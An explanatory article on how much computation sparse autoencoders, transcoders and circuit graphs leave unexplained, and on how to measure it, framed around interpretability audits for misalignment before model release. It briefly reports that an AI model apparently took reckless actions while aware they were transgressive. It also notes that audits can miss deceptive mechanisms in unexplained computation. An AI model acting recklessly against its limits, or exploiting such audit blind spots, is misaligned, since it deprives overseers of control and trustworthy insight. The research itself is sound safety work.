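# Unexplained residual computation in sparse-dictionary and circuit explanations of neural networks

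## What sparse dictionaries and circuits are meant to explain

Mechanistic interpretability is a field that tries to describe what a trained neural network does internally in terms people can understand. Two of its main tools for language models are sparse dictionaries, which break the network's internal numbers into a few readable parts at a time, and circuits, which trace how such parts affect one another to produce an output. Neither gives a complete account of the network, and the part they leave out is called unexplained residual computation.

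Unexplained computation matters most when an audit finds nothing. Developers now examine model internals before release. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (the report that accompanies a new model), Anthropic described experiments with dictionary features and attribution graphs, which are circuits traced for a single prompt. For a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, the audit methods included a dictionary trained on one middle layer of one snapshot from late in training, according to a third-party summary, *White-Box Interpretability*. Its features had labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". If none of those features became active in any test, an auditor would still have to report that the result does not cover computation in other layers, changes from later training, or whatever the dictionary failed to capture at its own layer.

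Showing that a model contains a mechanism requires explaining less of its computation than ruling the mechanism out, because the unexplained part could contain it. In June 2026, Anthropic cited interpretability analyses as evidence that Claude Mythos 5 is aware that some of its reckless actions are transgressive while it takes them. Such a finding can hold even if most of the model's computation remains unexplained.

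The field once hoped to explain all of a model's computation. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team historically aimed to decompose models fully into interpretable components, but that over the past year it has shifted towards immediate safety uses, such as monitoring for misalignment that a model does not put into words. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change in December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Since complete explanations are no longer either team's main goal, audits will probably keep relying on partial ones.

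### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each token from the ones before it. Nearly all current models are transformers, which pass a vector of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) described this process in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, and most later work uses their description. Each token starts as an embedding, a vector looked up from a table. Attention layers then copy information between token positions, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers transform the vector at each position using simple nonlinear units called neurons. Both kinds of layer read a running vector, called the residual stream, through a linear map and add their result back into it. At any depth,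 the residual stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers.

The residual stream has few dimensions relative to the number of neurons that write to it. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons that have already written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by 100 to 1.

The terms "residual stream" and "residual" are easy to confuse. The residual stream is everything the model carries forward, and it is named for a design in which each layer adds to what came before. The residual is what an explanation misses. A dictionary fitted to the residual stream leaves a residual of its own, but the terms are otherwise unrelated.

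Cross-entropy loss measures how well a model predicts a text. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the text and measured in nats. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, and a perfect predictor has a loss of zero.

Ablation means removing a component and measuring how the output or the loss changes. Zero ablation replaces the component's value with zero, mean ablation with its average over many texts, and resample ablation with its value on some other text. The choice can change how important a component appears. One that holds nearly the same large value on every input may look vital under zero ablation and unimportant under mean ablation. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore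 warn against comparing scores obtained with different ablations.

### Superposition

Individual neurons are hard to label because they rarely have one meaning each. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Training can favour such mixtures. In the paper's toy example, one on-off neuron helps predict the next token, which is different in each of four equally common, mutually exclusive contexts. If the neuron fires for one context only, the average loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82 nats. If it fires for two, the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.69 nats.

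The more general explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated it in small networks trained on synthetic data. Each feature has its own direction, and the directions are nearly at right angles, so one active feature looks like faint activity in others. If features are rarely active together, a nonlinear step can filter out most of this interference. Shi and colleagues give an example with three features in a plane, at 120 degrees to one another. When one feature is active with value t, the readouts along the three directions are t, −t/2 and −t/2, and setting negative values to zero recovers the feature exactly. When all three are equally active, their vectors cancel, and no method can distinguish the result from an activation with no active features. Sparse dictionaries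 build on the hypothesis that real language models represent features in a similar way, though how closely they do is not established.

### The sparse autoencoder and its error

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo superposition by learning a dictionary with many more directions than the activation has dimensions, and by rebuilding each activation from only a few of them. Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features trained on 8 billion activations. In the notation of Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, slightly simplified, an SAE computes

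$$f(x) = \sigma\big(W_{enc}(x - b_{dec}) + b_{enc}\big), \qquad \mathrm{SAE}(x) = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec},$$

and training minimises

$$\|x - \mathrm{SAE}(x)\|^2 + S(f(x)).$$

Here x is the activation. The encoder turns it into f(x), a long list of feature values, and σ leaves most of them at zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining value by that feature's direction, a column of the matrix W<sub>dec</sub>, and adds the results. The vectors b are learned offsets. The first term of the loss penalizes reconstruction error, and S penalizes feature activity.

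SAE designs differ mainly in σ and S. The original design sets negative values to zero with a ReLU and penalizes the sum of the feature values (an L1 penalty). A TopK SAE keeps the k largest values and needs no sparsity penalty. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each feature and adds a fixed penalty λ for every feature above its threshold. L0 is the average number of active features per token.

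Whatever the design, one identity holds for every activation:

$$x = \mathrm{SAE}(x) + \text{error}.$$

Engels and colleagues define the error as the activation minus its reconstruction, so the activation equals the reconstruction plus the error by definition. Other accounts make further assumptions. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for instance, models an activation as a sparse sum of feature directions plus noise. That model treats the remainder as noise, which is a hypothesis that subtraction alone does not support.

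A case with three dimensions shows where the error comes from. Take a dictionary of four features with directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8, 0). Set the offsets to zero, score each feature by its dot product with the activation, and keep only the highest score (TopK with k = 1). For the activation (3, 4, 1) the scores are 3, 4, 1 and 5. The fourth feature wins, and the decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (3, 4, 0). So

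$$(3, 4, 1) = (3, 4, 0) + (0, 0, 1).$$

The error vector is (0, 0, 1). Its squared length is 1, about 4% of the whole activation's squared length of 26. The dictionary has an entry for exactly this direction, but the entry stayed off because the sparsity limit allowed only one active feature.

A penalty of λ per active feature gives the same outcome. With λ = 2, using the fourth feature alone gives a squared error of 1 and a penalty of 2, for a total of 3. Activating the third feature as well removes the error but raises the penalty to 4. Minimizing the total therefore leaves the error in place, as it would for any component whose squared length is below λ.

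The L1 penalty also distorts the reconstruction. If the penalty is twice each feature's value, the fourth feature's value that minimizes the total loss is 4 instead of 5. The reconstruction becomes (2.4, 3.2, 0), and the error grows to (0.6, 0.8, 1). The reconstruction still has the right direction but is too short, an effect known as shrinkage. Newer designs largely remove it.

Some error is also unavoidable for geometric reasons. With k features active, every reconstruction lies in a flat slice of at most k dimensions. A dictionary has a vast but finite number of these slices, and if k is smaller than the dimension of the activation, they fill none of the space's volume. Activations that spread out in all directions will therefore almost never land exactly on a slice. Allowing more active features brings the slices closer to the activations. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*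 (2026) reports that the residual for Google's Gemma 3 1B, with a dictionary of 8,192 entries, fell from 0.28 at 32 active features to 0.23 at 64 and 0.20 at 128. The second doubling reduced the residual less than the first, and both made the description longer.

Making the dictionary ever larger and sparser instead creates a different problem. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that, in the limit, such a dictionary has one entry for each data point. It would then have no error, but it would no longer explain the network.

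Newer methods of reading activations also leave part of the activation unexplained. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) replaces the sparse code with a paragraph of text. One language model describes the activation, and a second rebuilds the activation from the description. The part that the second model cannot rebuild is again an error vector. Anthropic used these autoencoders in auditing Claude Opus 4.6.

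### Transcoders and circuits

An SAE describes what a vector contains at one place in the network, but not how the next layer transforms it. A transcoder is meant to describe that transformation. It has the same encoder-decoder structure as an SAE, but it takes an MLP layer's input and learns to produce that layer's output, so its error is the layer's true output minus the transcoder's output. A cross-layer transcoder reads the residual stream at one layer and helps approximate the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one.

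Transcoders are attractive because their features connect in a simple way. As Shi and colleagues explain, the direct effect of an earlier feature on a later one is the earlier feature's activation on the input multiplied by the dot product of the direction it writes and the direction the later feature reads. The dot product depends only on the weights, so it can be computed once and holds for all inputs. By contrast, the connection between two SAE features on either side of an MLP layer runs through the layer's nonlinearity and changes from input to input. However, the transcoder's dot product describes the model only as far as the transcoder imitates the MLP layer accurately, and the calculation does not bound how much imitation error could change the result.

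A circuit explains a behaviour as a graph whose nodes are features, neurons or attention heads, and whose edges record how strongly one node influences another on the way to the output. Engels and colleagues compare features to variables and circuits to the programs that operate on them. Circuits built from features can be much smaller than circuits built from neurons. In one study that Shi and colleagues review, about 100 SAE features accounted for most of a small model's behaviour on subject-verb agreement, whereas explaining half of it took roughly 1,500 neurons. Feature circuits usually include error nodes, which carry the dictionary's error forward without explaining it.

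### Four kinds of remainder

There are at least four ways to measure how much of a network's computation is unexplained, and the amount can be small by one measure and large by another.

Unexplained variance is the size of the error vectors relative to how much the activations vary. SAE training directly reduces it, and it treats all directions alike. In the example above, the error was 4% of the activation's squared length, however the model used the missing third number.

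Loss not recovered depends on that meaning. Researchers measure it by replacing the activation with its reconstruction, running the rest of the model and checking how much worse its predictions become. If the next layer in the example used only the third number, it would receive 0 instead of 1, and the 4% error would remove all the information it needed. The same error would have no effect if the layer ignored that number. The two measures can also rank trained dictionaries differently. *ReSAE* (2026) describes SAEs trained only on the part of each layer's activation that a linear map from earlier layers fails to predict. These SAEs explained less variance than ordinary ones on Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, but preserved its cross-entropy loss better when reconstructions replaced several layers at once.

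Some computation can remain unexplained by any node even when every activation is reconstructed well. Sharkey and colleagues observe that sparse dictionaries decompose the inputs and outputs of a network's mechanisms but don't describe the mechanisms themselves. Perfect lists of the features before and after a layer would still not show how the layer computes the second from the first. Transcoders fill part of this gap for MLP layers. Attention is harder to explain because the graphs built from cross-layer transcoders hold each attention pattern fixed at the value the model produced, so they can trace what a head copied but not why it attended where it did.

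The last gap arises when someone describes a feature in words, because the label can miss part of the feature's meaning. In a common test of a label, a language model predicts from the label alone when the feature will be active. Shi and colleagues found that trained dictionaries scored 0.90 on such a test, while dictionaries whose directions had stayed at or near their random starting values scored 0.87. A good score is therefore weak evidence that the label names something the model uses. Bricken and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which an explanation must cover both the inputs that activate a feature and its effects on later layers, and the two must agree. A label based only on the inputs doesn't describe those effects, so an auditor could see a harmless-sounding feature activate without knowing what it does in later layers.

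## Measuring how much is left unexplained

A dictionary leaves one error vector for every token, and researchers summarize millions of these vectors in a single number. Different measures can give very different impressions of how much is unexplained. For a dictionary that OpenAI trained on GPT-4 in 2024, the unexplained share was below 2% by one measure, but by another the damage was equivalent to losing about 90% of the model's training compute. The measures in this section apply to dictionaries; circuit graphs have their own replacement and completeness scores.

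### Squared error and explained variance

The most basic measure is the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared length of the error vector over N tokens:

$$\mathrm{MSE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \|x_i - \hat{x}_i\|^2$$

Here x<sub>i</sub> is the activation for token i and x̂<sub>i</sub> is its reconstruction. The MSE depends on the scale of the activations, so multiplying every activation and reconstruction by ten multiplies the MSE by a hundred, although the dictionary is no better or worse. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), which presents a suite of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 3 models, notes that the raw lengths of activations can vary by orders of magnitude between layers and between sites within a layer.

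The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) removes the scale by dividing the error by that of a trivial guess, which is to predict the mean activation x̄ every time. A perfect dictionary scores 0 and the trivial guess scores 1. "Explained variance" is 1 minus the FVU. However, there are at least three ways to do the division, and papers often don't say which one they used:

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{\sum_i \|x_i-\hat{x}_i\|^2}{\sum_i \|x_i-\bar{x}\|^2}$$

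$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{token}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{\|x_i-\hat{x}_i\|^2}{\|x_i-\bar{x}\|^2}$$

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{dim}} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_j \frac{\sum_i (x_{ij}-\hat{x}_{ij})^2}{\sum_i (x_{ij}-\bar{x}_j)^2}$$

The pooled version is a ratio of averages. *Gemma Scope 2* uses it, as do *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on artificial data, and *SharedSAE* (2026), which trains one dictionary for several models. The per-token version computes a ratio for each token and then averages the ratios. According to Stefan Heimersheim, an interpretability researcher at Apollo Research, SAELens, a library for training SAEs, and SAEBench, a common benchmark for them, use this version. The per-dimension version computes a ratio for each of the d numbers in the activation and then averages those.

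Pooled, per-token and per-dimension FVU can differ widely on the same data. In a two-dimensional example with six activations, two are at (10, 0), two at (−10, 0), one at (0, 1) and one at (0, −1), so their mean is (0, 0). A dictionary reproduces the four long activations perfectly but returns (0, 0) for the two short ones. The total squared error is 2 and the total variance is 402, so the pooled FVU is about 0.5%. The per-token FVU is 2/6, or 33%, because the dictionary explains none of the variance for two of the six tokens. The per-dimension FVU is 50%, because it explains none of the variance in one of the two dimensions.

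Heimersheim considers the pooled version, which is the standard definition in statistics, the sensible one. He could not find a natural quantity that the per-token version corresponds to, and describes it as giving more weight to activations close to the mean. But the example shows that the pooled version has a drawback for an audit, because anything the model represents with short vectors, or along directions that rarely vary, hardly affects the result.

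The choice of definition also matters on real activations. Heimersheim's results for Pythia-70M, a very small language model, made no sense next to SAEBench's, and Josh Engels pointed out that the two used different definitions. At one layer, one definition gave 20% of the variance as unexplained and the other gave 28% for the same reconstruction. Heimersheim attributed most of the gap to the definition and a little to forgetting to subtract the mean. Across the SAEs he plotted for a single layer, the two measures were roughly proportional, so either would rank those SAEs in about the same order. But the ratio between them changed between layers, so it is unsafe to compare figures from papers that use different definitions.

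Some papers report a relative error that does not subtract the mean. *SharedSAE*, for example, trains on the squared error divided by the activation's squared length, but evaluates with the pooled FVU. The two measures can differ widely. If every activation has a squared length of 100 and the mean activation has a squared length of 90, a dictionary that always returns the mean has an uncentred error of 10% and an FVU of 100%.

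Preprocessing changes the figure too. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) rescaled every activation to the same length before computing the error, so that long activations would not carry more weight in a pooled average. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a suite of SAEs for every layer of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, excluded activations of extreme length from training. These occurred most often in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, particularly at the first token of a sequence. McDougall and colleagues exclude padding and start and end markers from their averages. These exclusions are reasonable, since a few very long vectors can otherwise outweigh all the others, but the resulting figure does not cover the excluded positions.

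Published suites also differ in how much they report. The training section of *Qwen-Scope* lists dictionary sizes and the number of active features per token (50 or 100) but gives no reconstruction error. *Gemma Scope 2* plots both FVU and the change in the model's loss against the number of active features. It also lists measuring how much SAEs miss, and how much that matters in practice, as an open problem.

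Even when FVU is fully defined, a low value is weak evidence that the features are the ones the model uses. Heimersheim tested a much cruder method than an SAE on Pythia-70M. He grouped the activations into clusters and replaced each activation with the centre of its cluster, which is equivalent to using a dictionary with one active feature per token. This explained between 72% and 87% of the variance, while many SAEs explain 90% or more. He did not take the result as evidence for or against SAEs. But it means that most of the variance is easy to explain, so an auditor should be more interested in the last 10% or 20%.

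### Changes in the model's predictions

Because the model may depend on some directions far more than others, researchers also measure the rise in cross-entropy when the reconstruction replaces the activation:

$$\Delta\mathrm{CE} = \mathrm{CE}_{\mathrm{SAE}} - \mathrm{CE}_{\mathrm{orig}}$$

The result goes by several names, including delta loss and splice cost. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports it for nine models with 70 million to 9 billion parameters. With ordinary SAEs, the loss rose by 0.08 nats in Gemma-2-9B, 0.11 in Pythia-1.4B and 0.24 in Pythia-6.9B, the largest rise. A rise of 0.24 nats means the probability the model gives to the correct token falls by about 21% on average (geometric mean).

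The same paper tested SAEs that set the largest principal component of the activations aside and restored it after reconstruction. This cut the rise in loss by 44% in Qwen-2.5-7B and by 11% or less in the other eight models. The share of the rise due to this one direction would be hard to guess from a figure for total variance.

The rise in cross-entropy is averaged over tokens, so it can hide rare failures. Suppose the missing part of the activation matters on only one token in 10,000, where losing it raises the loss by 5 nats. The average loss would rise by 0.0005 nats, about 1/160 of the smallest rise in those nine models. Losing a mechanism that a model uses only in unusual circumstances would have this kind of effect.

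Cross-entropy also considers only the token that actually came next. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.5, "no" 0.4 and "perhaps" 0.1, and after the insertion it gives them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. If the text continues with "yes", the loss has not changed, although the model now strongly prefers a different second choice. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence does register the change, because it compares the whole distribution p of the original model with the distribution q after insertion:

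$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_t p(t)\,\ln\frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

In the example, the KL divergence is 0.42 nats. KL divergence is zero only if the two distributions are identical, and it is never negative, so changes on different tokens cannot cancel out. This makes it the stricter test, but it is still an average over the chosen text and measures only the output. It is therefore zero for two different internal computations that produce the same predictions. McDougall and colleagues also fine-tune some of their dictionaries to reduce KL divergence directly. For those dictionaries, a low value shows that the fine-tuning worked, which is less informative than the same value in a dictionary that was not trained to reduce it.

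### Loss recovered and the dispute over its baseline

A rise of 0.1 nats is hard to judge on its own, so many papers convert it into a percentage. Loss recovered compares the damage from inserting the reconstruction with the damage from deleting the activation:

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{CE}_{\mathrm{SAE}} - \mathrm{CE}_{\mathrm{orig}}}{\mathrm{CE}_{\mathrm{ablated}} - \mathrm{CE}_{\mathrm{orig}}}$$

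If the original loss is 2 nats, the loss with the SAE is 3, and the loss with the activation set to zero is 13, then loss recovered is 1 − 1/11, or about 91%. But the loss has risen by 1 nat, so the typical probability the model gives to the correct token has fallen from 13.5% to 5%.

The score is high because the baseline is so bad. In this example, zeroing the residual stream gives a higher loss than spreading probability evenly over 50,000 tokens, which would give ln 50,000, or about 10.8 nats. If the baseline were the mean activation instead, and gave a loss of 7 nats, the same SAE would score 80%. *SharedSAE* measures against the mean vector. According to *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026), SAEBench measures against zero and applies the same baseline to KL divergence, where its score is 1 minus the ratio of the SAE's divergence to the baseline's.

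*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy et al., 2024) used the zero baseline to compare a new type of SAE with the standard one. In the online discussion of the paper, Leo Gao of OpenAI objected that zero ablation drastically worsens the loss. He wrote that, by this measure, GPT-2 would probably recover 90% of GPT-4's loss while explaining only a tiny fraction of what GPT-4 can do. He suggested measuring how much less compute it would take to train a model that performs as badly as the one with the SAE in it.

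Two of the paper's authors largely agreed. Neel Nanda called the zero baseline "pretty sketchy" and said he preferred mean ablation, especially for the residual stream. But he thought the objection was irrelevant to this paper, which only compared one type of SAE with another. Arthur Conmy said they had used zero mainly for continuity with Anthropic's earlier work, and because a mean baseline requires specifying which text to average over. The revised paper would include all raw cross-entropy figures so that readers could rescale them.

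Nanda's defence is sound for comparing two SAEs that reconstruct the same activations on the same text, which is the comparison he had in mind. The denominator is the same for both, so loss recovered ranks them in the same order as the raw rise in loss. But an audit usually needs claims about a single SAE, such as "this dictionary explains 98% of the layer", or comparisons between layers or models. The defence doesn't extend to these because the denominator changes.

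The score can also reach 1 or more even when the dictionary hasn't captured everything. In *C2R* (2026), which proposes a new training penalty, all but one of the SAE types tested had a loss recovered of 1 or more. A value above 1 means that the model predicted the text slightly better with the reconstruction than without it. This happens when some of the changes to the model's predictions happen to help on that text and more than offset the changes that hurt.

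Dictionaries with mostly random directions also do well on these measures. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared trained SAEs with versions whose encoder or decoder was frozen at its random starting values. The frozen versions were only modestly worse on cross-entropy and KL divergence. A version whose decoder directions could move slightly from their starting values matched the fully trained SAEs and sometimes beat them. A dictionary can therefore preserve the model's predictions without finding the directions the model uses.

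### Compute-equivalent loss

Gao's suggestion became a measure in his own team's paper. Let L(C) be the loss of a model of the same kind trained with compute C. The compute-equivalent of a dictionary is the amount C′ for which

$$L(C') = \mathrm{CE}_{\mathrm{SAE}},$$

given as a share of the compute that went into the original model. Small rises in loss turn into large losses of compute because a model's loss falls slowly as compute grows. If each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.2 nats, for example, a rise of 0.1 nats leaves the equivalent of 32% of the compute, and a rise of 0.2 leaves 10%. At the same rate, the one-nat loss in the example above would leave a hundred-thousandth of it.

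The best-known result comes from Gao and colleagues, who trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens, taken five-sixths of the way through the network. Replacing the activations with the dictionary's reconstruction raised GPT-4's loss to that of a model trained with 10% as much compute. The same rise in loss gives a score of 98.2% on loss recovered against the zero baseline, which they report in a footnote "for completeness". The experiment is more than two years old and covers one layer of one model, so it doesn't show how much current dictionaries raise the loss.

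Conmy objected that the measure takes a lot of compute, because it requires the losses of smaller models as well as the SAE, and he saw it as a useful supplement to loss recovered, not a replacement. Gao answered that smaller models take little compute compared with the large one and that many model series already include them. Outsiders may be unable to calculate the measure at all. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, inserted an SAE into Gemma 2 9B and expected the result to be equivalent to significantly less training compute, but could not give a number because it had no access to that model's loss curves.

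The Pythia models were all trained on about the same amount of text, so their training compute is roughly proportional to their size, and the 2026 figures for them allow a rough estimate. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Pythia-6.9B had a loss of 3.205 nats with an ordinary SAE inserted, while Pythia-1.4B had a loss of 3.190 with nothing inserted. The SAE therefore made the larger model slightly worse than one with about a fifth of its parameters and training compute. With the version of the SAE that restored the largest principal component, the larger model did slightly better than the smaller one, at 3.180. These differences are small and come from only about 17,600 predictions per model, so they don't support an estimate more precise than "about a fifth". That is still much closer to Gao and colleagues' 10% than to what a loss recovered of 98% suggests.

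A compute-equivalent measures how much performance the model loses but does not identify the abilities affected. GPT-4 with a dictionary inserted need not behave like a smaller GPT-4. It could lose one particular skill but keep nearly all of its factual knowledge, or it could become slightly worse at everything, with the same average loss in either case.

All of these measures also assess only the dictionary, not the labels that people read. EleutherAI tested the labels by having a language model use them to predict which features should be active. The language model identified fewer than half of the active features. It correctly ruled out about 90% of the inactive ones, but only about 50 of the dictionary's 131,000 features are active on a typical token, so a 10% error rate wrongly activates about 13,000. When EleutherAI replaced the SAE's encoder entirely with these predictions, the performance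 of the model being explained almost completely collapsed, although an SAE with its encoder intact can preserve most of a model's predictions.

### Where the measures disagree

Reconstruction error (MSE) and loss often improve together. When Gao and colleagues varied only the size of their dictionaries and held the number of active features fixed, the rise in loss followed a clean power law in the MSE. But at the same MSE, TopK SAEs damaged the model's predictions less than other types of SAE did. And when they allowed many more active features after training than during it, the MSE became much worse while the loss worsened less.

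The rise in loss also depends on where the SAE is inserted. McDougall and colleagues found that FVU was roughly the same for SAEs on attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream, but that loss consistently rose more for the residual stream. This makes sense because an MLP or attention output is only one of the terms that the model adds up, so an error there leaves the others intact, while an error in the residual stream affects everything the later layers receive.

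*ReSAE* trains SAEs on only the part of a layer's activations that a linear map from an earlier layer does not predict, then adds the predicted part back. On four layers of Pythia-1.4B, ReSAEs explained less variance than ordinary SAEs (78% to 86%, compared with 82% to 90%, depending on the number of active features), but they gave a lower loss at every setting when each dictionary received the original model's activations. With 320 active features per layer, the ReSAE loss was 2.398 nats, compared with 2.260 for the untouched model.

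The advantage of ReSAEs was less consistent when the replacements ran in sequence, so that each dictionary received activations altered by earlier replacements. On Pythia-1.4B, ordinary SAEs were better with few active features, but ReSAEs were better with 160 and 320. On Gemma-2-9B, ReSAEs did better at every layer spacing tested, raising the loss by 0.74 to 1.09 nats, compared with 1.59 to 2.37 for ordinary SAEs. The comparison somewhat favors ReSAEs, because their reconstruction of a late layer also uses the features active at earlier layers. This extra information should also have helped them explain more variance, but they explained less than ordinary SAEs.

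These results also show how much a measurement of one layer leaves out. Even with the better method, replacing between four and seven layers in sequence raised Gemma-2-9B's loss by about a nat. Adding up the increases for individual layers can also overestimate their combined effect. With ordinary SAEs on Pythia-1.4B, replacing four layers together raised the loss by far less than the sum of the four separate increases, especially when few features were active.

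A further gap opens when an explanation combines several features. Circuits and steering both rely on the assumption that features with known separate effects have a predictable joint effect. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, tested this by taking the 16 most active features on a prompt, removing them in different combinations and measuring how a chosen output responded. If g(S) is the response when the model keeps the features in the set S, their additivity residual is

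$$\mathrm{SAR}_1 = \frac{\min_a \; \mathbb{E}\big[(g(S)-a(S))^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}\big(g(S)\big)},$$

where a ranges over all models that simply add up one effect per feature. Suppose either of two features alone raises the response by 1, and both together also raise it by 1. The best additive model then misses a third of the variation over the four possible combinations, even if the dictionary reconstructs the activation perfectly.

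This residual was small in many of the settings they tested. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral-7B, it was about 2%, compared with 12% when they randomly rotated the same features within their span. The residual was much larger for steering. When they combined 16 published steering directions in Llama-3.1 8B and measured the effect on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, an additive model left 64% of the variation unexplained. Adding terms for pairs of features reduced this to 39%.

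Ma and colleagues then tested whether FVU could have predicted such failures. For six SAEs at one site in Gemma-3 1B, they correlated the FVU on each prompt with two kinds of error in the additive model: predicting the wrong direction of change, and choosing a worse combination of features than the best one available. Across three tasks, the correlations ranged from −0.11 to 0.03 for FVU and from 0.20 to 0.43 for the additivity residual. The residual's higher correlations are partly due to the method, since the residual and the errors were computed from the same interventions. The experiment also left the reconstruction error in place throughout, so it could not show whether the reconstruction error itself mattered. It does show that, in one small model, a better reconstruction did not guarantee that the effects of its features would combine additively.

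| Measure | What a good value shows | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | The error vectors are short for that layer | Whether another layer or model is better explained |
| FVU, pooled | The dictionary captures most of the total variance | Failures on short activations or on directions that rarely vary |
| FVU, per token or per dimension | The relative error is small for the average token or dimension | The share of total variance; how it compares with a pooled figure |
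| Rise in cross-entropy | The model predicts the test text almost as well as before | Changes that cancel out; large failures on rare tokens |
| KL divergence | The model's whole output distribution stays close on the test text | Rare failures; behaviour on other text; whether the internal steps match |
| Loss recovered | One SAE does less damage than another at the same site | How good an SAE is in absolute terms, or across layers and models |
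| Compute-equivalent loss | The damage is small on the scale of progress between models | Which abilities the model has lost |
| Additivity residual | Separate feature effects predict joint ones | What the reconstruction error contributes |

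## What reconstruction error is made of

Larger dictionaries remove some reconstruction error. But in the middle layers that researchers have studied most closely, part of the error barely shrinks as dictionaries grow, so larger dictionaries alone may not eliminate it. This part has no settled explanation.

### A floor under the error

Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs of many sizes on GPT-4 activations and fitted a formula to the results. For a dictionary of n features with k active on each token, the share of variance left unexplained is

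$$L(n,k) = \exp(\alpha + \beta_k \ln k + \beta_n \ln n + \gamma \ln k \ln n) + \exp(\zeta + \eta \ln k).$$

The first term falls as a power of the dictionary size n. The second does not depend on n, so it is the error that would remain however large the dictionary became. With the fitted values, this remaining error is about 0.20 when 32 features are active. A dictionary of 16 million features would have another 0.10 from the first term, so adding features could remove only about a third of its total error. Allowing 128 active features lowers the remaining error only to 0.18. The formula applies only while k, the number of active features, is small compared with the dimension of the activation.

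Gao and colleagues had not expected a constant term, because an arbitrarily large dictionary can reproduce any activation, but the formula fitted substantially worse without one. They suggest that activations mix components with different amounts of structure, and that dictionaries are slowest to learn the least structured ones. As an extreme case, they trained SAEs on pure Gaussian noise with 768 dimensions. The error fell as n<sup>−0.04</sup>, compared with about n<sup>−0.26</sup> for GPT-2 small activations of similar dimension. At these rates, halving the error takes about 33 million times as many features for the noise, compared with 14 times as many for GPT-2 small. A component that shrinks so slowly would look constant over any range of dictionary sizes anyone could train, so the error floor need not be permanent.

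### Predicting the error from the activation

The formula describes only the average size of the error. Engels and colleagues examined the error vectors themselves, using 329 published SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran the models on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens and discarded the first 200 tokens of each, because SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily. This left about 247,000 activations. They fitted linear regressions on 150,000 of these and tested them on the rest.

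Writing e for the error vector and x for the activation, they fitted three kinds of regression:

- ‖e‖² ≈ a · x, which predicts the squared length of the error from the activation.
- e ≈ Bx, which uses a matrix B to predict the whole error vector from the activation.
- ‖e<sub>large</sub>‖² ≈ c‖e<sub>small</sub>‖², which predicts a large SAE's error on each token from a small SAE's error on the same token, using a single number c.

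The activation explained 70% to 95% of the variance in the size of the error in most cases, though less in the first and last few layers. Simpler predictors, such as the activation's length or the model's loss on the token, did significantly worse. Token identity predicted the error's size better than the activation did, but only in the first few layers.

The full error vector was harder to predict than its size alone. The matrix B explained between 15% and 72% of the vector's variance, with lower values for wider dictionaries and for those with more active features. The Gemma Scope reconstructions were still about 10% too short, but B did more than correct for this shrinkage. If it had only done that, its predictions would have had a cosine similarity near 1 with the activation, but the actual similarity was about 0.5.

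In every pair of SAEs tested at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the larger SAE mostly failed on the same tokens as the smaller one. Researchers can therefore use a small SAE to estimate where a larger one will do badly before they train it, although these predictions became less accurate as the difference in size grew.

A linear map can predict some reconstruction errors but not others. If a dictionary has no feature for the third number in an activation, that number always ends up in the error, and a matrix that copies it predicts the error exactly. Now suppose a dictionary has a feature for each of two numbers but can use only one feature per token. The activation (3, 4) leaves an error of (3, 0), while (4, 3) leaves (0, 3). The smaller number always ends up in the error, and no linear map can select the smaller of two numbers.

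### Linear and nonlinear error

Engels and colleagues use the regression on the error vector to split it in two, and then consider what could cause each part. Their account involves five terms:

- Linear error is the part of the error that the best linear map of the activation predicts, Bx.
- Nonlinear error is the remainder, e − Bx.
- Absent features are features that the model uses and the dictionary lacks.
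- Introduced error comes from features that the dictionary does have but reproduces with the wrong value or a slightly wrong direction.
- Encoder error is whatever a better choice of feature values would remove while leaving the dictionary's directions as they are.

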